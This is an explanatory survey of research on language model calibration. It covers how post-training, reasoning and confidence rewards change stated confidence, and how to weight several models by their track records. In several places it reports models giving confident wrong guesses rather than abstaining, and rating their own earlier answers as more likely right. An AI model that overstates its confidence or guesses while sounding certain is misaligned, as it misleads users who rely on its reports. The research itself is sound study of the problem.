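Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general argument. Take all the texts to which a model gives a probability above some cut-off. Let $\hat{p}$ be the total probability that the model gives to these texts, and $q$ the share of real text that they make up. Now multiply the model's probabilities for these texts by a factor $s$, and rescale all its probabilities so that they still add up to 1. The average loss changes by

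$$-q\ln s + \ln(s\hat{p} + 1 - \hat{p})$$

The slope of this expression at $s = 1$ is $\hat{p} - q$. If the model gives these texts too much or too little probability, the slope is not zero, so a small adjustment would lower the loss, and training will tend to make it. The argument covers only one cut-off, so it is a weaker guarantee than a low ECE.

A calibrated base model can still state falsehoods. No pattern predicts a person's birthday, so a model that has read too little about someone can only spread its probability over many dates. The date it writes will still read like a plain statement of fact, because only its probabilities show the doubt. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appears only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about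 20% of birthdays wrong.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. Newer base models are fairly well calibrated even at small sizes, so scale has less room to improve them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested a smaller and a larger base model from each of three families on MMLU. The larger model's expected calibration error (ECE) was slightly lower in Llama 3.1 (0.057 against 0.066) and Qwen3 (0.040 against 0.043), but higher in Gemma 3 (0.103 against 0.062).

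Scale helps much less with entropy calibration, which concerns long passages of text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared a model's entropy, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over text the model writes, with its log loss, which is the same average over text people wrote. The model's entropy is calibrated if the two are equal. Its writing becomes incoherent if its entropy is too high and repetitive if it is too low.

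Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with about half a billion to 72 billion parameters. As the models generated text, their entropy rose further above their log loss. For Wikipedia passages and short stories, this gap shrank in proportion to model size raised to the power of about −0.05, so a model ten times larger would have a gap only about 11% smaller. For computer programs, the power was about −0.3, so a model ten times larger would have a gap about half the size.

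These results are compatible with the finding by Kadavath and colleagues. A multiple-choice test measures one prediction, made after the model reads text written by a person. Cao and colleagues measured up to 1,024 predictions in a row, most of which followed the model's own words. One unusual word can make the text unlike what the model saw in training, and so make each later prediction less certain. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the text is true. A large base model could therefore give accurate probabilities for options A to D and still become less certain as it writes an essay.

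### How post-training changes token probabilities

Reinforcement learning rewards good answers, and a model can often get more reward by abandoning calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%, and each is right that often. Picking at random in those proportions makes the model right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, compared with 60% if it always picks A. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, which improves accuracy but damages calibration. Training on human preferences has a similar effect because it concentrates probability on the answers people like best.

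OpenAI's results, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that calibration also worsened after post-training in all six of their models. The table compares each base model with its post-trained version in the normal chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained | ECE, base → post-trained |
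|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 → 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 → 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 → 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 → 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 → 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 → 0.245 |

The chat format caused only a small part of the worsening in calibration. On average, post-training raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 without the format, and the format added another 0.027.

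Size made little difference to the base models' calibration but a large difference after post-training. In each family, post-training raised the larger model's ECE by at most about half as much as the smaller model's. In Gemma 3, accuracy explains much of this difference. The post-trained 4B model had an ECE of 0.42 and was wrong 42% of the time, while the 27B model had an ECE of 0.25 and was wrong 26% of the time. ECE would match the error rate if a model gave nearly 100% probability to every option it picked. The larger model would then be better calibrated only because it made fewer mistakes, as in many of the studies of stated confidence.

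Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite two explanations of how human-preference training causes overconfidence. Jixuan Leng and colleagues found that reward models, which score replies during training, often give confident replies higher scores whether or not they are right. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which a model concentrates on the preferred answer and ignores alternatives that may be correct.

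For a time, asking models to state their confidence seemed to avoid this damage. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five chat models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that their stated confidence was often better calibrated than their probabilities. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for its probabilities. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often improved calibration further. On a set of science questions, ChatGPT's ECE fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four.

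Stated confidence was not always better calibrated, though. When Claude 1 gave one guess, its stated confidence was worse calibrated than its probabilities on two of the three tests. Tian and colleagues also had to estimate the probabilities by asking each question ten times and counting the answers, because many of the companies did not publish token probabilities. This means they compared a model's stated confidence with how consistently it answered.

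The six newer models show the opposite result. In the chat format, their ECE was 0.41 to 0.71 for stated percentages and 0.11 to 0.42 for token probabilities. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made each model rate all four options in turn, so three-quarters of the stated percentages were for wrong answers. This is a much harsher test than rating only the answer a model chose, so the results don't show that stated confidence has worsened since 2023.

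### More confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. A chat model receives a conversation labeled to show which parts came from the user and which from the model. The researchers put the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They asked in three ways and averaged the results over the six models on MMLU.

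| How they measured confidence | Extra confidence when the answer was the model's own | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" when asked whether the answer is right | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

The abstract's "up to 26%" is the highest of these three averages, and individual models varied widely. On the seven-step scale, Qwen3 30B was 46 points more confident in its own answers, while Llama 3.1 70B was only 2.5 points more so. The effect wasn't reliably weaker in larger models. For stated percentages, it was weaker in the larger Llama model but stronger in the larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models.

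A tendency to agree with users would have had the opposite effect and made models more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for that answer. In the multiple-choice test, this evidence was false because the researchers had chosen the answers and placed them in the model's turn.

The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and open-ended questions, with average increases of 7.5 to 19.6 points. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, was 7.6 to 22.2 points more confident in its own answers on MMLU.

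The proposed fix is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. It needs no further training, and a chatbot user can try it by pasting an answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right. On MMLU, it brought calibration close to that of the base models, but some overconfidence remained. Confidence in the four options should total 100%, but the total averaged between 135% and 243% when the answers appeared to come from the user, compared with 198% to 315% for the model's own answers.

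The improvement in ECE may also overstate how useful the fix is. Three of the four options are always wrong, so anything that lowers confidence overall will improve calibration in this test. The fix makes models less confident, but it may not make their confidence much better at identifying mistakes. The researchers did not report AUROC, and their plots show little separation between right and wrong answers.

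### When guessing is the best policy

How developers score answers can also encourage guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess is right with probability $p$, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better even when $p$ is tiny. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

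They propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is the confidence that the test requires. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Since abstaining scores zero, answering pays only when $p$ is greater than $t$.

| Required confidence, $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
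| 67% | 2 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, when the formula gives 3. Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1 in its net score, and Ghosh and colleagues used a penalty of 2 in the bet they offered to small models.

Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering. Without it, a cautious model outscores a bold one only when the penalty for wrong answers is heavy. If the instructions give the threshold, a single model can do well under either a heavy or a light penalty by comparing its confidence with the threshold.

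This argument explains guessing better than a confident tone. If the grader checks only the answer, "Canberra" and "probably Canberra" get the same mark. Tests also influence training only indirectly. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Those scoring rules show what developers have an incentive to optimise, but not how much the incentive changed any particular model.

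*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of such a change. It compares ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which usually learn to reason at length by being rewarded for correct results. Across two tests of factual knowledge, the chat model Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 left 76. On the harder test, SimpleQA, accuracy rose only from 5.3% to 7.3%, so most of the extra answers on that test were probably wrong.

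In the 14-billion-parameter models, the number of unanswered questions fell from 1,136 to 102, and accuracy on SimpleQA fell slightly. Further reinforcement learning hardly changed that number at either size. These models therefore seem to answer "I don't know" less often mainly because they were trained to imitate a model that rarely gave that answer. DeepSeek-R1 itself left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same company.

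### Longer reasoning helps in some tests and not in others

Reasoning models guess more on these factual tests, but their stated confidence is often more informative. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with chat models built on the same base models. Across six sets of questions, the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The exact count is uncertain because the paper gives identical results for two of the reasoning models, probably through a copying error.

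Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of the improvement. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and its chat counterpart got 64%. The reasoning model still had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Yoon and colleagues also interrupted a model's reasoning at different points to ask for its confidence. Confidence fell when the model considered another possible answer and rose when it rejected that answer.

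Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied how long one model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, reasoned before answering. They added "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop too early. On 270 questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with up to 500 tokens of reasoning. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. On questions that only required recalling a fact, 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, although accuracy hardly changed.

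At least some models seem to have an internal confidence signal even without reasoning at length. Kumaran and colleagues changed how often a model abstained by altering a pattern of internal activity linked to confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that a model has no internal signal of its uncertainty until it writes out alternatives, which is probably too strong. Reasoning may help a model put the signal into words.

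A single reasoning attempt also misses some of the uncertainty. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) had three reasoning models answer the same questions several times. On mathematics, stated confidence from a single attempt had an AUROC of 0.71. Combining stated confidence with agreement between two attempts raised it to 0.84. Neither signal alone did as well with eight attempts, so the two contain partly different information.

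Other studies found that additional reasoning didn't help, or even did harm. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested models on climate science statements that experts had labelled with confidence levels. Reasoning models did best overall, but giving them more time to think made them more overconfident. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that such results occur because a longer argument becomes more consistent with itself, and the model then reports higher confidence even if the argument is wrong.

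Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. With each estimate, the model gave a range that it was supposed to be 95% sure contained the true value. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

More capable models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company. Opus's estimates also had a typical error of about 23%, compared with about 90% for Haiku's, so its ranges would have contained the true value more often even if they had been the same relative width as Haiku's.

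Across the nine reasoning models, more effort made the ranges wider but did not significantly change how often they contained the true value. The results for individual models are harder to interpret because some answered fewer questions at low effort. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions at its lowest setting because it used up its allowance first.

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models, while Hobor and colleagues and the climate study mostly gave more time to models that were already reasoning. A model may consider the main alternatives in the first few hundred tokens, then only strengthen the case for an answer it has already chosen. But Podolak and Verma found further gains with much longer reasoning, so this can't be the whole explanation. They also measured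 only how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, which can improve even as a model becomes more overconfident.

The effect of training also depends on the type of question. On competition mathematics, Zeng and colleagues found that training on reasoning reduced Qwen2.5-32B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.752 to 0.240, but accuracy also rose from 10% to 66%, which could explain the whole reduction. Skywork-32B, a version with further reinforcement learning, was only 51% accurate but had an ECE of 0.183. Its mean confidence was therefore at most 70%, which suggests that the further training made it less confident. On SimpleQA's factual questions, however, Skywork-32B was no better calibrated than the original chat model.

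### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model's stated confidence directly. Wang and colleagues describe a method called RLCR, by Mehul Damani and colleagues, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence $c$. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second subtracts the Brier score. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

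$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average of 0.36 if it states 60%, and about 0.24 if it states 95%. The highest average reward is $p^2$, where $p$ is the chance of being right, so it rises with accuracy. A model therefore can't do well by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

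The model may rarely try the confidence values that would earn the most reward. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies the model writes, and the models that Wang and colleagues tested seldom stated low confidence. The researchers prove that when a model nearly always states the same value, training pushes it only very weakly to change, even if the value is far from correct. After training with RLCR, an 8-billion-parameter model was 39.1% less accurate on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but only 9.7% less confident.

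They therefore added an earlier training stage called CalibSFT. For each question, they collected 50 replies from the model and gave each reply a confidence target, based equally on the model's success rate on the question and whether that reply was right. They then trained the model on equal numbers of examples for each target, so it learned to use the whole scale. The model learned its confidence from all the replies, but its reasoning only from the correct ones.

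### What models learn about their own accuracy

Even direct training may teach a model less about its mistakes than its scores suggest. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten fairly small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions came from science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers tested each model on topics left out of its training.

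Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the researchers read the later predictions from the models' internal activity instead of asking the models to state them.

Yax and colleagues then checked whether the predictions followed accuracy or consistency, meaning how strongly a model favours one answer, right or wrong. For a question with $M$ options, they defined consistency as

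$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its chance of being right is only 1%, but its consistency is 0.88.

For Qwen3.5-9B, predictions on new medical topics correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model therefore gave high predictions for many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test problems were very similar to the training problems, although they were from a separate category.

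Other comparisons support similarity between training and test questions as the explanation. After training on arithmetic, models made predictions that tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across all the datasets, predictions tracked accuracy more closely when a test question resembled the training questions, and consistency more closely when it did not.

The models seem to have learned two separate ways to judge whether their answers were right. On familiar subjects, they learned how often they tend to be right, as an outside observer could. On unfamiliar subjects, they relied on how strongly they favoured one answer. This can reveal when a model is guessing, but not when it strongly favours a wrong answer. Since the study used small models that answered without reasoning, larger models or reasoning models may do better.

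### Changing confidence without changing capability

Wang and colleagues' experiments show how much training can change a model's confidence while its accuracy stays about the same. The table below compares versions of Qwen3-8B, with figures averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems. As before, mean confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus ECE.

| Training | Accuracy | Highest possible mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
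|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 59.3% | 93.7% | 0.344 | 0.719 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64.2% | 95.7% | 0.315 | 0.732 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 72.7% | 0.142 | 0.799 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 79.8% | 0.145 | 0.824 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 75.8% | 0.086 | 0.863 |

CalibSFT alone changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. The original model's mean confidence was probably close to its upper limit of 93.7%, because it gave mostly high figures even for wrong answers, so training must have lowered it by about 20 points. The models Zeng and colleagues tested changed in the opposite direction, from often saying "I don't know" to almost never saying it, with little change in accuracy on SimpleQA. Training can therefore make a model more or less hesitant without making it much more or less capable, which may also explain some of the large differences in guessing among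 the strongest models.

Training that makes a model more hesitant does not always make it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On eight sets of questions outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone made the model's confidence more realistic on average, reducing ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, and accuracy rose by one point. But the model's confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.657 to 0.612.

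## What confidence says about capability

Someone who reads "It's probably Canberra" could conclude that the model may be a strong one whose answers deserve trust, because it hedges. They could also conclude that this answer is more likely to be wrong than the model's other answers, because the model hedged here. Both can be true at once, as they were for the invented Model S, but the first depends on evidence of how confidence differs between models, and the second on evidence of how one model's confidence varies from question to question.

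### From a hedge to a strong model

The reasoning about the model has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Weak models usually sound confident.
2. Strong models usually hedge.
3. So a model that hedges is probably strong.

The evidence that weak models give confident wrong answers is fairly good. All eleven small models that Shen tested had a median stated confidence of 80% or more, though a few small models, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, often decline to answer. The evidence that strong models hedge their correct answers is much weaker. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on several tests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was close to 100% almost regardless of the question.

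Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would depend on how many models of each kind there are. Suppose that 50 of 100 models are strong, and that 60% of the strong models and 20% of the weak ones hedge. Then 30 strong models and 10 weak ones hedge, so a hedging model has a 75% chance of being strong. If only 10 of the 100 are strong, 6 strong models and 18 weak ones hedge, and the chance falls to 25%. The chance also falls if developers teach weak models to hedge. If half of the weak models in the first example hedged, it would be about 55%.

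The medical exam results of Omar and colleagues give the strongest support for inferring higher capability from lower confidence. The five models with a mean confidence of 80% or more averaged 54.6% accuracy, and the five below 70% averaged 68.1%. When each of the confident models is paired with each of the less confident ones, the less confident model is more accurate in 22 of the 25 pairs.

Within each group of five, however, the more confident models tended to be more accurate. The two least confident of the twelve models, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B, were also the least accurate of the five below 70%. A reader could have used confidence to guess a model's group, but not to find the best model in it.

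A test of newer models had similar results, with a clear exception. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three short handwritten answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and hedged of the three, and the weaker models usually attributed it to an adult.

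| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Accuracy and confidence had a correlation of about −0.5 across the six models, which could easily arise by chance with so few. The most accurate model was among the least confident, and the least accurate was the most confident, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was the second most accurate and almost as confident as DeepSeek V4.

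Lee's test also measures a narrow kind of capability. It has only three texts, chosen so that the obvious clue to the writer's age is misleading. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 are not weak models in general. Even Fable 5 was right about the 17-year-old's text only 26% of the time when Lee asked for the writer's age without offering the three choices, compared with 92% when he offered them.

A model's confidence on one test is a poor guide to its capability. GPT-4o did well on the medical exams while expressing little confidence, but on Lee's test it looks like a typical weak model. Someone who knew only its confidence would have drawn opposite conclusions about its capability from the two tests.

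Training can also make a model hesitant without changing its capability, as CalibSFT did, and so can a short prompt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) got GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o to explain the same answers in three tones by telling them to mention that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". A company could add such an instruction to the prompt of any model, however weak.

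A humble tone after a mistake is also a poor sign of capability. When Lee revealed the right ages and asked for explanations, DeepSeek V4 usually began by thanking the user, and it used the word "stereotype" or a related form in 68 of 114 replies, far more than any other model. Yet in sessions where it hadn't been told the ages, it was the least accurate and most confident of the six models.

Across the combined answers of the eleven models in the study by Michael and colleagues, higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy, so a doubtful answer was more likely to be wrong. In principle, a hedge could instead be a good sign when the reader doesn't know which model wrote the answer, as it was in the invented pool of answers from Models W and S. How finely a model grades its confidence may be a better clue to its strength than how low the figure is. Most of the models rounded to the nearest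 5%, but on the life-expectancy task only 61.1% of the reasoning models' figures were multiples of 5.

When people know which model they are using, as they usually do, its accuracy on questions like theirs is much better evidence of its capability than how confident it sounds.

### When two models disagree

The difference between stated confidence and a track record matters most when two models disagree. Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and a weak model and a strong one make their mistakes independently. The weak model answers yes with 95% confidence, and the strong one answers no with 65%.

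Exactly one of the two must be right. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, give the formula for this case. If the first model is right with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, the chance that the first one is right, given that they disagree, is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+(1-p)q}$$

The stated figures give A about a 91% chance of being right. Now suppose that, in past answers, the weak model was right 60% of the time when its stated confidence was 95%, and the strong model was right 80% of the time when its stated confidence was 65%.

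| | Using stated confidence | Using track records |
|---|---|---|
| Only the weak model is right | 0.95 × 0.35 = 33.25% | 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% |
| Only the strong model is right | 0.05 × 0.65 = 3.25% | 0.40 × 0.80 = 32% |
| Chance of A, given that they disagree | 91% | 27% |
| Chance of B, given that they disagree | 9% | 73% |

When a weak model's confident answer conflicts with a strong model's hedged one, their track records favor the strong model, even though stated confidence alone would favor the weak one. The more credible answer in such a disagreement comes from the model that has been right more often at the confidence it just stated.

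Real models' mistakes are not independent, because the models learn from much of the same text. In this example, shared mistakes would strengthen the case for B. Independent models with these track records would both be right 48% of the time. If they were both right 54% of the time instead, the strong model alone would be right on 26% of questions and the weak one alone on 6%, so B would have an 81% chance of being right.

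Shared mistakes do more harm when models agree, because the second model's answer then adds less evidence than it seems to. Elahi and colleagues studied 30 pairs of open models that exchanged their reasoning before giving a final answer. They first corrected each model's confidence using sample questions, then fitted a discount factor to the combined evidence. The best factor was typically 0.65, so the combined evidence was about two-thirds as strong as it would have been if the models were independent.

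### Votes weighted by confidence

The same problem arises when a system asks several models and takes a vote. A designer may want more confident models to count for more, and the simplest method is to add up the stated confidence behind each answer. In the example above, A would win by 0.95 to 0.65. This method gives too much weight to an overconfident model and too little to a strong model that hedges.

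The best weights for independent models depend on accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives the standard result for yes-or-no questions, where a model that is right with probability $p$ should have the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A model that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one that is right half the time gets zero. A model that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because its vote is evidence for the other answer.

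The formula gives bad results if stated confidence replaces $p$. The weak model's 95% becomes a weight of 2.94 and the strong model's 65% becomes 0.62, so five strong models at 65% would be needed to outvote one weak model at 95%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) compared ways of combining models on MMLU-Pro. One group contained three strong models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4. The other added four models of varying strength, including the small gpt-oss-20b. Each model stated a probability for every answer option.

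| Method | Three strong models | Seven unequal models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Majority vote | 87.0% | 84.2% |
| Average of stated probabilities | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| Average weighted by past accuracy | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| Average weighted by past probabilities | 88.0% | 87.8% |

For the method in the last row, Zheng and Zhang set aside a fifth of the questions in each subject and scored each model by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% loses 1.2 points on that question, while one that gives it 1% loses 4.6. A model therefore loses much of its influence when it makes confident mistakes.

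In the unequal group, averaging the stated probabilities was slightly worse than a plain majority vote and 4 points worse than using track records. The small difference from the majority vote suggests that using raw confidence did little harm compared with counting every model's vote equally. The larger loss came from ignoring the models' track records. Even the best method did no better than the best model alone on this test, although it was 0.8 points better on the easier MMLU.

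Averaging did have one advantage over the majority vote, which was that it produced fewer confident wrong answers. The seven-model group was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions when it averaged probabilities and on 5.0% when it voted. Disagreement among the models lowered the group's average confidence.

Other experiments also support judging models by their track records. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) had three models of roughly similar reliability debate questions, then weighted them by past reliability and ignored their stated confidence. This beat a plain vote by 1.7 percentage points. When all three models agreed, they were still wrong 18% of the time.

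Researchers can also estimate models' reliability without an answer key, by looking at how the models' answers agree and differ. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports that replacing each model's single vote with its full distribution over the answers raised a group's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, and that weighting the models by their estimated reliability then added another 5.5 points. However, the group's confidence was far too high, averaging 99.1% when its accuracy was 76.9%.

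Some systems correct for differences between models before counting votes. ReConcile, a method described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), rescales each model's stated confidence because "90%" may mean different things from different models. Letting the models discuss the question is not a reliable substitute. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of models tend to compromise rather than follow their best member, even when the prompt identifies the expert.

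Weighting answers by confidence is safer when they all come from one model, because their confidence ratings share a scale. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times. Weighting its answers by stated confidence beat a plain majority vote, and scores from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels.

The gain from using confidence can be small, though. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) used token probabilities to weight up to 512 attempts by the same model. With the least confident tenth removed, weighted voting was about 9.3 percentage points more accurate than a single attempt, but only 0.3 points more accurate than a plain majority vote.

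Equally capable models can differ in how useful their confidence is, depending on how they were trained. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares versions of a model trained with different rewards. Two of them were almost equally accurate on a single attempt, at 62.7% and 62.9%. Weighting votes by confidence improved on a majority vote by 1.5 percentage points for the version whose reward also covered confidence, and by 0.4 points for the other. In a third version, trained with the RLCR reward, the weighting lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

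### From confidence to the correctness of one answer

In Lee's study, most models were no more likely to be right when they were more confident. The correlation between confidence and correctness was positive only for Claude Fable 5, at 0.12. It was close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, which were more confident when they were wrong. Each model's confidence also stayed within a narrow range, so it was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

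The negative correlations probably reflect the misleading texts and may not apply to ordinary questions. Elsewhere the relationship is usually positive but weak. On the medical exams, no model's average confidence was more than 6 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Confident wording is also a weak sign of accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong expressions of certainty, while the accuracy of two Llama 3.1 models was about the same whatever the wording.

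If confidence is too high but still somewhat informative, a developer can try to correct it afterwards. Shen proved three results about what such corrections can achieve in a system that answers a question when its confidence is above some threshold and otherwise defers the question to a person.

**Rescaling does not improve the ranking.** Suppose a correction turns 95% into 70%, 90% into 55% and 80% into 30%, and always turns a higher original figure into a higher corrected one. The answers at 55% or above after the correction are the same ones that were at 90% or above before it, with the same mistakes among them. The same is true at every other threshold. The correction can make "70%" mean that 70% of such answers are right, but the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes stays the same.

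**Temperature scaling cannot repair a model that is always more than 50% sure and less than 50% right.** Temperature scaling is a common correction that divides the log-odds of the confidence by a number $T$:

$$\ln\frac{\hat{c}}{1-\hat{c}} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $c$ is the original confidence and $\hat{c}$ the corrected one. A confidence of 95% becomes about 57% when $T$ is 10 and 50.7% when $T$ is 100. It approaches 50% as $T$ grows but always stays above it, because dividing positive log-odds by a positive $T$ leaves them positive. If the model's accuracy is $a$, its expected calibration error (ECE) therefore stays above $0.5 - a$.

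Gemma3-1B got 25.5% of the ARC science questions right. Temperature scaling cannot lower confidence past 50%, so it could not bring the model's ECE below 0.245. It reduced the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one number and then adds another, can lower confidence past 50%, and it reduced the ECE to 0.030. Like the invented Model C, the model was then well calibrated, but its confidence did not indicate which answers to trust, because its AUROC was still almost at chance.

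**A developer can use a sample of 200 questions to certify when a model should answer.** The developer runs the model on 200 questions with known answers and looks for the lowest threshold for answering at which the error rate is acceptable. The error rate in the sample may be low by luck, so Shen uses a standard statistical bound, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be. The bound is stricter when there are more thresholds to choose from, because one of them is more likely to look good by chance. If the bound is within the acceptable rate, the system gets a certificate that holds with 95% confidence.

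The requirement is strict. The models used about 20 different confidence levels on average. With 20 possible thresholds and an error limit of 20%, a model that answered all 200 questions could get only about 24 (12%) wrong. With a limit of 10%, it could get only about 8 (4%) wrong.

Three of Shen's 22 combinations of model and test qualified at the 20% limit:

| Model and test | Questions answered | Errors among those answers | Errors if it answered everything |
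|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

No model qualified at the 10% error limit. Qwen2.5-14B's true error rate on ARC was below 10%, but a sample of 200 was too small to prove it. With an error rate of about 8%, proof would have required a sample of nearly 2,000.

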